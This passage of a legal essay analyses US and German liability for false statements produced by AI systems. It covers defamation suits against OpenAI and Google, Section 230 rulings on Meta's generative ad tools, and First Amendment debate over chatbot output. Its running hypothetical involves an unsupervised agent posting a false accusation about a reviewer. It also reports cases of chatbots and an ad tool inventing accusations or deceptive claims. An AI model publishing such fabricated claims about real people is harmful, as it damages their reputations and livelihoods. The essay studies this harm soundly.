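Only the first of these grounds depends wholly on the disclaimers and on Riehl. The disclaimers played a smaller part in the ruling on actual malice, where Cason treated them as evidence of OpenAI's good faith. Her negligence ruling would stand without any disclaimer because it rested on Walters's lack of evidence. The absence of damages does not legally depend on Riehl's disbelief either, but it is unsurprising given that the only known reader rejected the story the same day.

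A post on Eric Goldman's blog concludes that Walters was too weak a case to teach much about when developers are liable. It also notes a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice: a dominant company largely sets that practice, so it will probably always meet the standard, while smaller firms may not be able to afford to. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) similarly reads Walters as reassuring for developers but decided on narrow grounds, with harder cases still pending.

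### Complaints that came before the output

Starbuck's suit against Google is harder because he alleges that he complained first. In December 2023, he found that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

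The 22 statements in his suit all came after those notices, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include false accusations of rape and stalking, and false claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Several put him at the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

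Google asked Adams to dismiss the suit for lack of publication, actual malice and damages. It did not rely on Section 230. She refused on 24 July 2026, under a standard very generous to Starbuck. To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a plaintiff needs only a "reasonably conceivable" claim, which is closer to possibility than to the plausibility that federal courts require, and the judge must accept the factual allegations as true. Her ruling therefore means little more than that Starbuck may be able to prove his case.

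To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI, though his lawyer conceded that they might be hard to identify later. He also alleged that his children and colleagues had received other false claims, and he cited an answer from the AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a system that, by his own account, routinely produces fabricated claims. Adams replied that she couldn't reject the figure at this stage, because that would require her to infer in Google's favour that the system's answers were never true.

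Google also cited Walters, but Adams distinguished it mainly because Cason had ruled after the parties gathered evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. A claim in Delaware would therefore not automatically fail because a reader, like Riehl, disbelieved the output, although the court would still have to decide how a reasonable reader would understand it. She refused to consider Google's disclaimers yet, because nothing before her showed which warnings had appeared to the users who read about Starbuck.

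Starbuck's most unusual evidence of actual malice is again the AI's own output, which described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before any evidence had been presented, that the system could understand its own design and report it accurately. Claims Journal lists this among the first-of-their-kind issues that she identified but did not decide.

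The theory will probably be weak once there is evidence to test it. A chatbot that produces a confession of bias may be continuing the conversation in the direction its user took it, and Google argues that manipulative prompts produced this one. A model doesn't ordinarily have access to its developers' motives. Like the false accusations, the confession is fluent text with no verified basis. Internal documents or testimony about how Google built the system would be far better evidence, and the ruling gives Starbuck a chance to look for them.

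His notices are more promising, and they don't depend on trusting the chatbot. Adams thought it possible that they identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but didn't. None of this has been proved. Neither side had given her the notices, so she didn't know which statements they mentioned. She accepted that a refusal to retract can support an inference of actual malice, as can fabricated sources.

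Starbuck had brought similar claims against Meta in April 2025. They settled that August, so the dispute set no precedent, and he went on to advise the company on AI bias.

A second court has since let a case against Google continue. James Keene, whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. One of them allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. That ruling is in one respect stronger than the one in Starbuck's case, because federal courts require more from a complaint than Delaware courts do.

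Google had again relied on its disclaimer. *Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the company argued in a January brief to a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts. That argument is awkward for a search engine, which people generally use to find facts. Durkin treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a factual dispute, so he did not have to decide how much protection it would give.

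Keene, like Starbuck, has to prove actual malice, and his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 focuses on what Google knew. He says he complained in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI. He alleges that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as being in prison for life. If he can prove that sequence, Google will find it hard to claim that nobody there knew the statement was false, though he will still have to connect that knowledge to the people responsible for the Overviews.

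### A private business with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may not need to prove actual malice. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

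Wolf River alleges that an AI Overview made the claim and cited sources that did not contain it. One customer allegedly dropped a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

Volokh considers Wolf River's suit against Google considerably stronger than some earlier cases, because the business does not appear to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In Wolf River's case, unlike Walters's, readers also believed the output and acted on it.

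So far the only reported ruling is procedural. Google had 30 days after receiving the letter with the $24.7 million figure to move the case to federal court, but it took nearly three months. In January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. No ruling on liability appears to have followed. If one comes, it could be the first to test a negligence claim against a developer by a plaintiff who can show lost customers.

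### Does a complaint oblige the company to act?

In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh argues that a company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if someone alerts it that its software regularly produces specific false statements about them and the company doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop this. He would also allow private plaintiffs to recover proven losses caused by negligent design.

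The notice argument is appealing because a court need not decide what a machine knew or whether engineers should have predicted a particular lie. After a clear complaint with evidence, a person at the company knows that a specific sentence is false. If the company keeps supplying that sentence to the public, it is in much the same position as a newspaper that reprints a story after learning that it is wrong. Walters does not rule this out, because OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors were a defense to a general accusation of carelessness, and they would be a much weaker defense to a complaint about one known falsehood.

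Developers can reply that correcting a model is harder than deleting a newspaper article, because the model doesn't store the accusation as a sentence that someone can find and remove. It may produce the accusation for one prompt and not another, and repeat it in different words after an attempted fix. Google made a related argument when it objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found no authority that required Starbuck to explain this in his complaint, so Google can still raise the objection once there is evidence.

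The reply is right that a company can't guarantee perfect correction, but Volokh asks only for reasonable steps. A search company can stop showing AI summaries for searches on one person's name without repairing its model. A chatbot company could filter out answers that combine a name with a particular accusation. Filters miss paraphrases and can block true statements about other people with the same name. Those flaws are a reason to accept an imperfect filter as reasonable, but they don't justify doing nothing. Correction is harder for a developer that has released its model for anyone to download, because it can't change the copies that other people are running.

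Keene's lawsuit shows how hard it is to decide which later statements a notice covers. The life-sentence claim that allegedly reappeared in 2026 is close to the one he had reported a year earlier, but he is also suing over newer summaries that describe him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google can argue that nobody had told it those descriptions were false. If each new wording needed a new report, victims would always have to wait for the model to repeat the accusation before they could act. But a rule that one report covers every later error about the same person would come close to making the company guarantee the accuracy of everything its model writes about anyone who has ever complained. A sensible middle position would be for a report to cover the same accusation in other words, but not a different accusation.

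Companies also receive complaints from people who dislike true statements. A company that fears liability may suppress those statements too, because checking them costs money and nobody is likely to sue over their removal. This is a reason to require that a complaint identify the falsehood and offer some evidence.

### When nobody asked the question

Cason's first ground would not help Mara much, because people who scroll past her app's post have seen no warning under a text box. A label such as "automated account" might make some of them cautious, but it gives them no particular reason to doubt this claim. The gossip comparison would therefore fit Mara better than it fitted OpenAI.

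The developer's disclaimers may even hurt Mara. In its 2023 terms, OpenAI told users to verify ChatGPT's drafts and take "ultimate responsibility" for what they published. If Mara had accepted similar terms, her developer could cite them to shift blame to her, and the reviewer could cite them as evidence that Mara knew she should check. The reviewer never agreed to the terms, so they can't waive her own claim against the developer.

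Cason's reasoning on negligence applies here much more fully. The developer can still argue that knowing its model makes mistakes does not by itself make it careless. Mara can argue something similar about using the model, but the reviewer can respond that Mara could have taken the obvious precaution of reading the drafts before they went out. To avoid Walters's mistake, the reviewer would need evidence that careful operators do this, at least for posts about named people.

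This assumes the reviewer is a private figure. If she runs a well-known budgeting blog, a court might treat her as a public figure for disputes about budgeting apps, and she would then have to prove that Mara knew the accusation was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Mara's leaving the agent unsupervised while she slept looks careless, but it isn't obviously the same as recklessly disregarding the truth of a statement she had never seen.

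A complaint would help the reviewer less than it helps Starbuck or Keene if the agent posted only once. Courts generally look at the defendant's state of mind at the time of publication. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood after the company has received a complaint publishes it again, but Mara's single post went out before anyone complained. If she ignores the reviewer's email and leaves the post up, a court might treat her refusal to retract as evidence of her state of mind at publication, but she hadn't read the post then.

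If the agent repeats the accusation the following night, Volokh's argument applies directly to Mara. She has read the email and knows what the agent is likely to do. She can't defend herself by saying the model is hard to correct, because she only has to turn the agent off.

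## Do Section 230 or the First Amendment shield anyone?

Deciding fault is slow and expensive, so anyone the reviewer sues will try to end the case before a court gets that far. Two federal laws might help. Section 230 can protect a defendant from liability for somebody else's words. The First Amendment can protect a defendant's own words, because it limits what government may do about speech, and a court that awards damages is part of the government.

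### The text and the test

Shortly before Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, a trial court held in Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy that an online service that curated its users' posts could be held liable as their publisher. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that this ruling penalised responsible moderation (Carson, 2026, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*).

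Under the central provision, subsection (c)(1), a court may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of a statement that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information provided online. Because partial responsibility is enough, one statement can have several providers.

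*Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) sets out the three-part test that courts generally apply for Section 230 immunity. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker, and somebody else must have provided the information. Courts read the first part broadly, and Ryan thinks many generative AI systems would satisfy it. A claim meets the second part if it would require the defendant to edit, remove or police other people's content, as a defamation claim over a hosted post would. Disputes about AI therefore mostly concern whether somebody else provided the information.

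The leading case on the third part is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (Ninth Circuit, 2008). The website made people looking for a room answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and then used the answers to match them. The court refused to protect the site for those questions, but protected it for whatever users chose to write in a free-text box. An order in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026) restates the resulting rule that a company loses its protection if it "contributes materially" to the illegality of the content, but not if it merely improves the content. The *Roommates.com* court explained that a site stays protected if it corrects a user's spelling, but loses protection if it deletes the "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting.

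### Stock scams and Meta's advertising tools

The closest cases to an agent's post so far concern advertisements. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued Meta after scammers used his likeness to promote fraudulent cryptocurrency investments on its platforms. In June 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts of the federal court in Northern California refused to dismiss the suit. Forrest alleged that Meta's tools helped determine what the finished ads looked like, and Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute that prevented dismissal under Section 230. The parties are now exchanging evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

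On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court ruled on two similar schemes. In both, ads on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show respected financial figures offering stock tips. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups, where the scammers urged them to buy shares in a small Chinese company. These were "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which organisers drive up a share price and sell before it collapses.

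The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta were investors who had lost money. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, which discusses three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format chose the images and layout most likely to perform well, Dynamic Creative mixed and matched the advertiser's material, and Advantage+ Creative used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The complaint alleged that scammers had used these tools to run at least 86 variations of ads featuring the Wall Street analyst Savita Subramanian.

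A Reuters journalist had tested Advantage+ Creative by asking for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool repeated that offer in several ads and added its own line about "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg reasoned that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but that Meta had still created it. He therefore found it plausible that the ads came from Meta as well as the scammers, and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

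Seeborg decided the other case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose identities scammers had stolen. Scammers posing as the Florida adviser John Suddeth had recommended shares in Pheton Holdings, which lost about 90% of its value within minutes on 29 July 2025. According to the complaint, the scammers made and uploaded the ads themselves, and Meta's software chose whom to show them to. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had developed the false message by amplifying it.

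Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions that treat features for connecting users as neutral tools. In Dyroff, a man died after a drug sale that a website's discussion groups had allegedly facilitated. In Doe v. Grindr, men assaulted an underage boy they had met through a dating app. Section 230 protected both operators because other people had supplied the harmful communications.

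The investors in Bouck alleged that Meta's software wrote part of the ads, while the advisers in Suddeth made no such allegation, so the different results don't show that Meta behaved differently in the two schemes.

Neither ruling decides what happened. Seeborg had to accept the investors' allegations, so nobody has proved that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative for these ads. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that Bouck does not bind other courts and that appeals courts might never adopt it. Section 230 is also an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to show that it applies, and a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that might defeat the defence.

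The investors lost in June anyway, on securities-law grounds. The advisers filed a narrower complaint that dropped their claims about the ads. They conceded that the impersonation took place only inside encrypted WhatsApp groups, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026). Meta calls the concession "fatal", because the scammers' private messages are plainly other people's content. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that Seeborg called Meta's arguments "very compelling" at a hearing in August.

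The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think Bouck decided the Section 230 question wrongly. They argue that a generative tool is as neutral as a targeting tool because it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers and its output depends on what the user types. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the tool only rephrases a scammer's promise of absurd returns, because the scammer supplied the part that made the ad illegal. It is much less persuasive when the tool adds a new false claim, such as that the system is "proven". Roommates.com seems to require courts to distinguish these situations, but Seeborg did not have to do so at such an early stage.

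### When the platform supplies the agent

Suppose the social network itself had offered Mara a built-in agent to promote her app. The network would then be writing content as well as hosting it, and Bouck suggests that its protection as a host would not cover what its agent wrote. In one respect its position would be worse than Meta's, because the scammers asked for a fraudulent ad. Mara's instruction, "promote my project", contained nothing false or unlawful, so the entire accusation would have come from the network's software.

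Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, concludes that a platform can lose its Section 230 protection "relatively easily" through AI enhancements to deceptive ads, and that the ruling should worry many company boards. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one broad reading in which Section 230 covers whatever a model copies from a user or a source, but nothing new that it writes.

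In a case against X in December 2024, the same federal court held that the company did not lose its protection by moderating posts with generative AI. A built-in agent that hides spam should therefore be much less risky for a network than one that writes posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises platforms to keep hosting separate from generating and to label what their AI writes. Labels would help a court work out who wrote which sentences, but they wouldn't turn the AI's sentences into someone else's content.

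Bouck may also affect what courts take a company to know. The investors accused Meta of aiding fraud, a claim that required actual knowledge. Meta replied that its ad review was largely automated. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job. He thought Meta might have acquired knowledge as soon as a scammer typed a plainly fraudulent request into the AI tool. Goldman objects that Seeborg dealt superficially with the hard question of when a machine "knows" something. The objection seems right, and Seeborg's reasoning also fits poorly with the defamation cases, where courts look for knowledge in the people responsible for the statement. If other judges follow him, though, operators and developers will find it harder to argue that they lacked knowledge because no human read a message.

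### Did somebody else provide the model's words?

Mara's developer would need to show that the accusation came from another information content provider. Carson told the senators that a company bears significant responsibility for creating the output because it chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the conditions under which it runs. Under the statute, responsibility "in part" is enough, so the developer would lose even if Mara's prompt also contributed.

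Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google. He said that AI which generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and that such output is not protected. The Court later resolved the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said the same year that Section 230 "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason. His recollection is evidence of what Congress intended, but judges often give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote.

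The argument for immunity starts from the fact that models learn from text other people wrote. The verbs Gorsuch used come from the part of Section 230 that describes the services Congress meant to cover, including software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content. A developer could argue that a language model does the same on a larger scale.

Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the plaintiff can show that the falsehood did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, speak by rearranging words and patterns they have encountered, yet they can still commit defamation. The definition of covered software doesn't help the developer much either. It lets the developer meet the first part of the test, but it doesn't make the model's sentences someone else's, as the third part requires.

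The Section 230 argument is stronger when a model closely follows a real source. If an AI system accurately quotes a defamatory newspaper article, the newspaper provided the defamatory part. If the system summarises the article fairly in new words, the developer can still argue that it added nothing unlawful. But if the summary reports an allegation as a conviction, the developer has contributed the falsehood. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that the treatment of AI outputs that evaluate, transform or summarise content was still an issue of first impression.

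The other argument for immunity rests on users' prompts, and its strength depends on the prompt. Someone who types an accusation and asks the model to correct the grammar has supplied everything defamatory in the result, so the developer is in much the same position as a website that fixes spelling. Mara's four-word instruction is at the opposite extreme.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, argues against categorical immunity for AI. It also finds that the Section 230 analysis depends closely on how a system works, and it urges courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. If courts protect a system that copies sentences but not one that paraphrases, developers have a reason to prefer copying, even when a paraphrase with more context would mislead fewer readers.

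A plaintiff may also be able to avoid the dispute by suing over the product's design. Quinn Emanuel points to cases in which courts let such claims proceed even though third-party content contributed to the harm. The reviewer could allege that the developer negligently designed a model that invents accusations. She would still have to prove negligence, which Walters failed to do against OpenAI.

### Could Mara claim protection?

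Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so Mara could try to invoke it. She would argue that the developer is "another information content provider" because its model wrote the accusation, and that she contributed nothing to what made the post unlawful.

This argument is stronger than it first appears. If Carson is right that developers are responsible for creating their models' output, the developer is an "information content provider" under Section 230. Under Roommates.com, immunity also depends on whether the defendant contributed to the illegality, and Mara asked only for promotion.

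Mara's Section 230 defense probably still fails. In Bouck, the scammers' part in creating the ads did not stop Meta from being a provider too, and by the same logic the developer's part doesn't stop Mara from being one. She ran the agent to produce posts for her and gave it her app's account, and the network received the post from that account. Courts developed the material-contribution test for services that receive content from independent users, and Mara, whose own software posts on her instructions, is not much like one of those services.

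If Mara and the developer could each avoid liability by blaming the other, the reviewer might have nobody to sue, which also counts against Mara. Reason raises the related possibility that a chatbot could be a separate provider, and quotes Volokh's warning that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The statute requires a provider to be a "person or entity", and it would be odd to read those words as covering software that can't be sued.

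Mara's argument would be stronger if she had forbidden posts about individuals and the agent had evaded her filter. It would be hopeless if she had told the agent to attack the reviewer.

### The network that carried the post

The social network has the best claim to protection, because the post came from outside the company. Whether a person or software wrote it makes little difference. Even Carson, who opposes immunity for AI developers, accepts that Section 230 may protect a platform that hosts content users made with AI tools.

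A complaint from the reviewer probably wouldn't change this. Carson explains that older law distinguished publishers from distributors, who merely passed material on and could be liable if they knew it was harmful and did nothing. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protects online services even after they receive notice. Even if the reviewer sent the network proof that the accusation is false, the network could therefore leave the post up without becoming liable. Starbuck's and Keene's complaints to Google may have more effect because they concern text that Google's own systems generated.

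Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. The Second Circuit protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested content from Hamas, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in Dyroff. But in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit refused to protect a feed that had shown a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". The network would be safe almost anywhere if it had merely stored Mara's post, but if its software had pushed the post to thousands of people, it might have to defend itself in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

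A platform can also lose protection by working with suppliers of unlawful material. In August 2025, the Second Circuit allowed the US government to pursue EZ Lynk, whose system distributed software for defeating cars' emission controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had collaborated with the makers of that software before launching its system. Goldman objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* that all app stores work with developers to make sure their products are compatible. His objection would matter to a social network built for AI agents, because it has to offer operators technical help. Publishing instructions for connecting an agent looks like ordinary hosting, but helping someone build an agent that smears people would look more like what EZ Lynk allegedly did.

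### People who repost it

Someone who shares the accusation without adding anything has a good defence under Section 230, because the statute covers users and the words came from another provider. Goldman argues that it can protect even someone who republishes the words verbatim on their own website.

Section 230 may not protect a comment that someone adds to a repost. Two Missouri state senators reposted a message on X that wrongly identified a man as an illegal immigrant who had carried out a shooting at a Kansas City Chiefs parade. Richard Brattin added a call to close the border, and his colleague Hoskins added a longer comment about violent illegal immigrants with guns. In October 2025, a federal court refused to dismiss the claims against either senator under Section 230, because their captions were their own content. Goldman agrees that the law didn't protect the captions, but he thinks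 the claim against Brattin should have failed because a call to close the border is not a false statement about anyone. His distinction is sensible, because adding a caption should remove protection for the caption without making the reposter liable for the original message.

A new headline can have the same effect. In Chabot v. Frazier (2025), a Texas appeals court declined to protect a man who republished a news story under a headline stating that a state representative had been dishonorably discharged from the Dallas police. He had allegedly been told about the story's errors, and the broadcaster had already published a corrected version.

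These cases would also apply to operators whose agents repost on their own. If another person's agent shared the accusation unchanged, its operator could claim the protection Section 230 gives users. But agents tend to add a sentence of comment, and an operator may count as the provider of that comment even without having read it.

### A defence that can take years

Even a defendant with a good Section 230 defence may have to pay for a long lawsuit. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit on 10 August, Meta had appealed immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss claims about addictive features on Facebook and Instagram. The court dismissed the appeal, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability and gives no right to avoid the lawsuit itself, so a defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing.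 Trial judges can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in this litigation had refused Meta's request for one on a related set of claims.

*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the ruling will burden services and users without Meta's resources and encourage services to remove lawful speech. The concern is reasonable for a small forum or a person who reposted something. Judges can still dismiss weak cases at the start, as Seeborg did in Suddeth, but the ruling matters when the judge gets that first decision wrong.

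### Bills in Congress

In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection. Fortune (2025) reports that an objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Carson told the Senate committee that legislation from the two senators would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), the announcement from Hawley's office, instead describes a law that would classify AI systems as products so that people they harm could bring product liability claims. Such a law could help the reviewer's case against the developer even if it did not change Section 230.

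The Sunset Section 230 Act goes furthest. It would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, and Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced it on 18 December 2025 with eight other sponsors from both parties (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies*, 2025). Repeal would affect the social network and people who repost an agent's post much more than the developer or Mara, who probably have no protection to lose. Courts would have to decide whether to revive the old rules on distributors, under which the reviewer's complaint to the network could matter a great deal.

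In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft, not yet formally introduced, that combines several of these ideas. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* describes a nearly 300-page text that would repeal Section 230 and includes the Hawley-Durbin product liability rules. It would also require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. That duty might not cover the reviewer, who was not a user of the model. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

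### Is a model's output anyone's speech?

The First Amendment would not give Mara or the developer immunity from a defamation suit, since people pay damages for defamation even though human speech is protected. If a court treated the post as speech, the constitutional rules on fault would protect the defendants, including the actual malice requirement if the reviewer is a public figure. Whether AI output counts as speech matters more for laws that restrict what AI systems may say, and for negligence suits over output that is harmful but not defamatory or fraudulent.

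Law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no rights, its developer did not choose the particular message, and the user did not write it. Salib was largely concerned that if outputs were protected, free-speech claims would block laws on AI safety.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson had defended the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They based protection on the rights of AI systems' creators, of people who use the systems to express themselves, and of people who read the output. Two of them had also argued against categorical immunity under Section 230. The positions are compatible because a writer can have free-speech rights and still be liable for a lie.

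Salib's argument is strongest where nobody intended anything like the message. Mara did not intend the accusation, but she did intend to publish messages promoting her app, and a newspaper's owner doesn't lose First Amendment protection by failing to read every article. The post's readers also have an interest in receiving it, though a weak one when the content is a false accusation. Salib's argument could also hurt defendants, because the actual malice rule exists to protect speech. A court that found no speech might not require the reviewer to prove actual malice, even if she were a public figure.

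### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on the issue came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, as it had barred similar claims about other media.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando rejected that argument for the time being. The company had compared chatbots to media that already have protection, but Conway wrote that it failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left her free to reconsider once there was evidence.

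She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as the Free Speech Center notes. Listeners' rights help a developer because they apply even if the developer didn't mean to say anything. One free-speech advocate in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that without protection for output, the government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or interracial marriage. The advocate compared the chatbot suits to Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, where the Supreme Court in 2011 struck down a California restriction on selling violent video games to minors.

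AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the ruling, and the free-speech group FIRE argued in a brief that it broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. They have a point that readers experience a chatbot's sentences as speech, and that a government free to censor them would have great power over what people read. Conway's question was still fair, because people at a game studio write the dialogue in a video game, while nobody at Character Technologies wrote or chose what the chatbot told Setzer. A court could accept that difference and still protect the output for its readers' sake.

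No appeals court will decide the issue in this case, so Conway's order remains one trial judge's refusal to decide it early. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

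### Does claiming the speech give up Section 230?

A defendant who invokes both laws seems to contradict itself, because it claims the words as its own expression under the First Amendment but says under Section 230 that someone else provided them. In a follow-up to its earlier client alert, Crowell & Moring describes the supposed trade-off: the more the content is the platform's own, the less Section 230 protects the platform and the more the First Amendment should.

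In Anderson, the Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so fell outside Section 230. It relied on the Supreme Court, which had recently indicated that a platform's curation of posts can be expressive.

This reasoning goes too far when applied to hosting and ranking. A newspaper expresses a judgment by choosing which readers' letters to print, but the readers still wrote the letters. A social network can likewise have a First Amendment right to arrange its feed while other people provide the posts. The First Amendment can protect the act of selecting, while Section 230 protection depends on who provided the material. Section 230 would protect very little if every choice about what to publish made the chosen material the platform's own.

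Platforms can lose a First Amendment argument and still be unsure of protection under Section 230, as a California case shows. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a state law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He compared the feeds to a mirror of users' own interests and held that they were not the platforms' expression. The law firm Crowell & Moring infers that Section 230 should therefore cover such feeds, but Davila did not address Section 230, and his ruling is on appeal. The firm also warns that platforms might lose both protections for features that add new material to users' content.

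The contradiction is much more serious for generated text, because both defences concern the same sentence. If Mara's developer claims the accusation as its own expression, it comes close to admitting that it was at least partly responsible for creating the accusation. American courts usually let defendants argue inconsistent defences in the alternative, so the developer would not automatically forfeit Section 230, but the reviewer could quote its First Amendment argument against it in her reply.

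By relying on listeners' rights, a developer can defend readers' access to the text without calling itself the speaker. Character Technologies benefited from that approach, though Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, wonders what a company's First Amendment role is if it does not claim to be the publisher. The developer in Mara's case would lose little by choosing the First Amendment over Section 230, because its claim that somebody else wrote the accusation was already weak.

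## Have courts outside the United States reached different answers?

Section 230 and the First Amendment don't bind foreign courts. German courts have gone furthest so far in holding companies responsible for AI output. In several rulings since 2024, they have treated false AI-generated statements as those of the company that presented them, without asking whether anyone was careless. They didn't have to ask largely because the plaintiffs sought injunctions rather than damages.

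### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The most detailed of these rulings is LG München I (2026), issued on 28 May 2026 by a regional court that hears larger civil cases at first instance. The plaintiffs were a publishing house, which sells books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a related company. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed "subscription traps" and frequent name changes among the signs of the supposed scam, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations.

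Google's AI had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned one of those companies and did not mention the publishers. On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, which replied that it could not handle complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. They complained again through the form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

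Google argued that it was only running a search engine, so it had no duty to act until someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had adopted that rule for search results in 2018. It reasoned that people can't use the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists.

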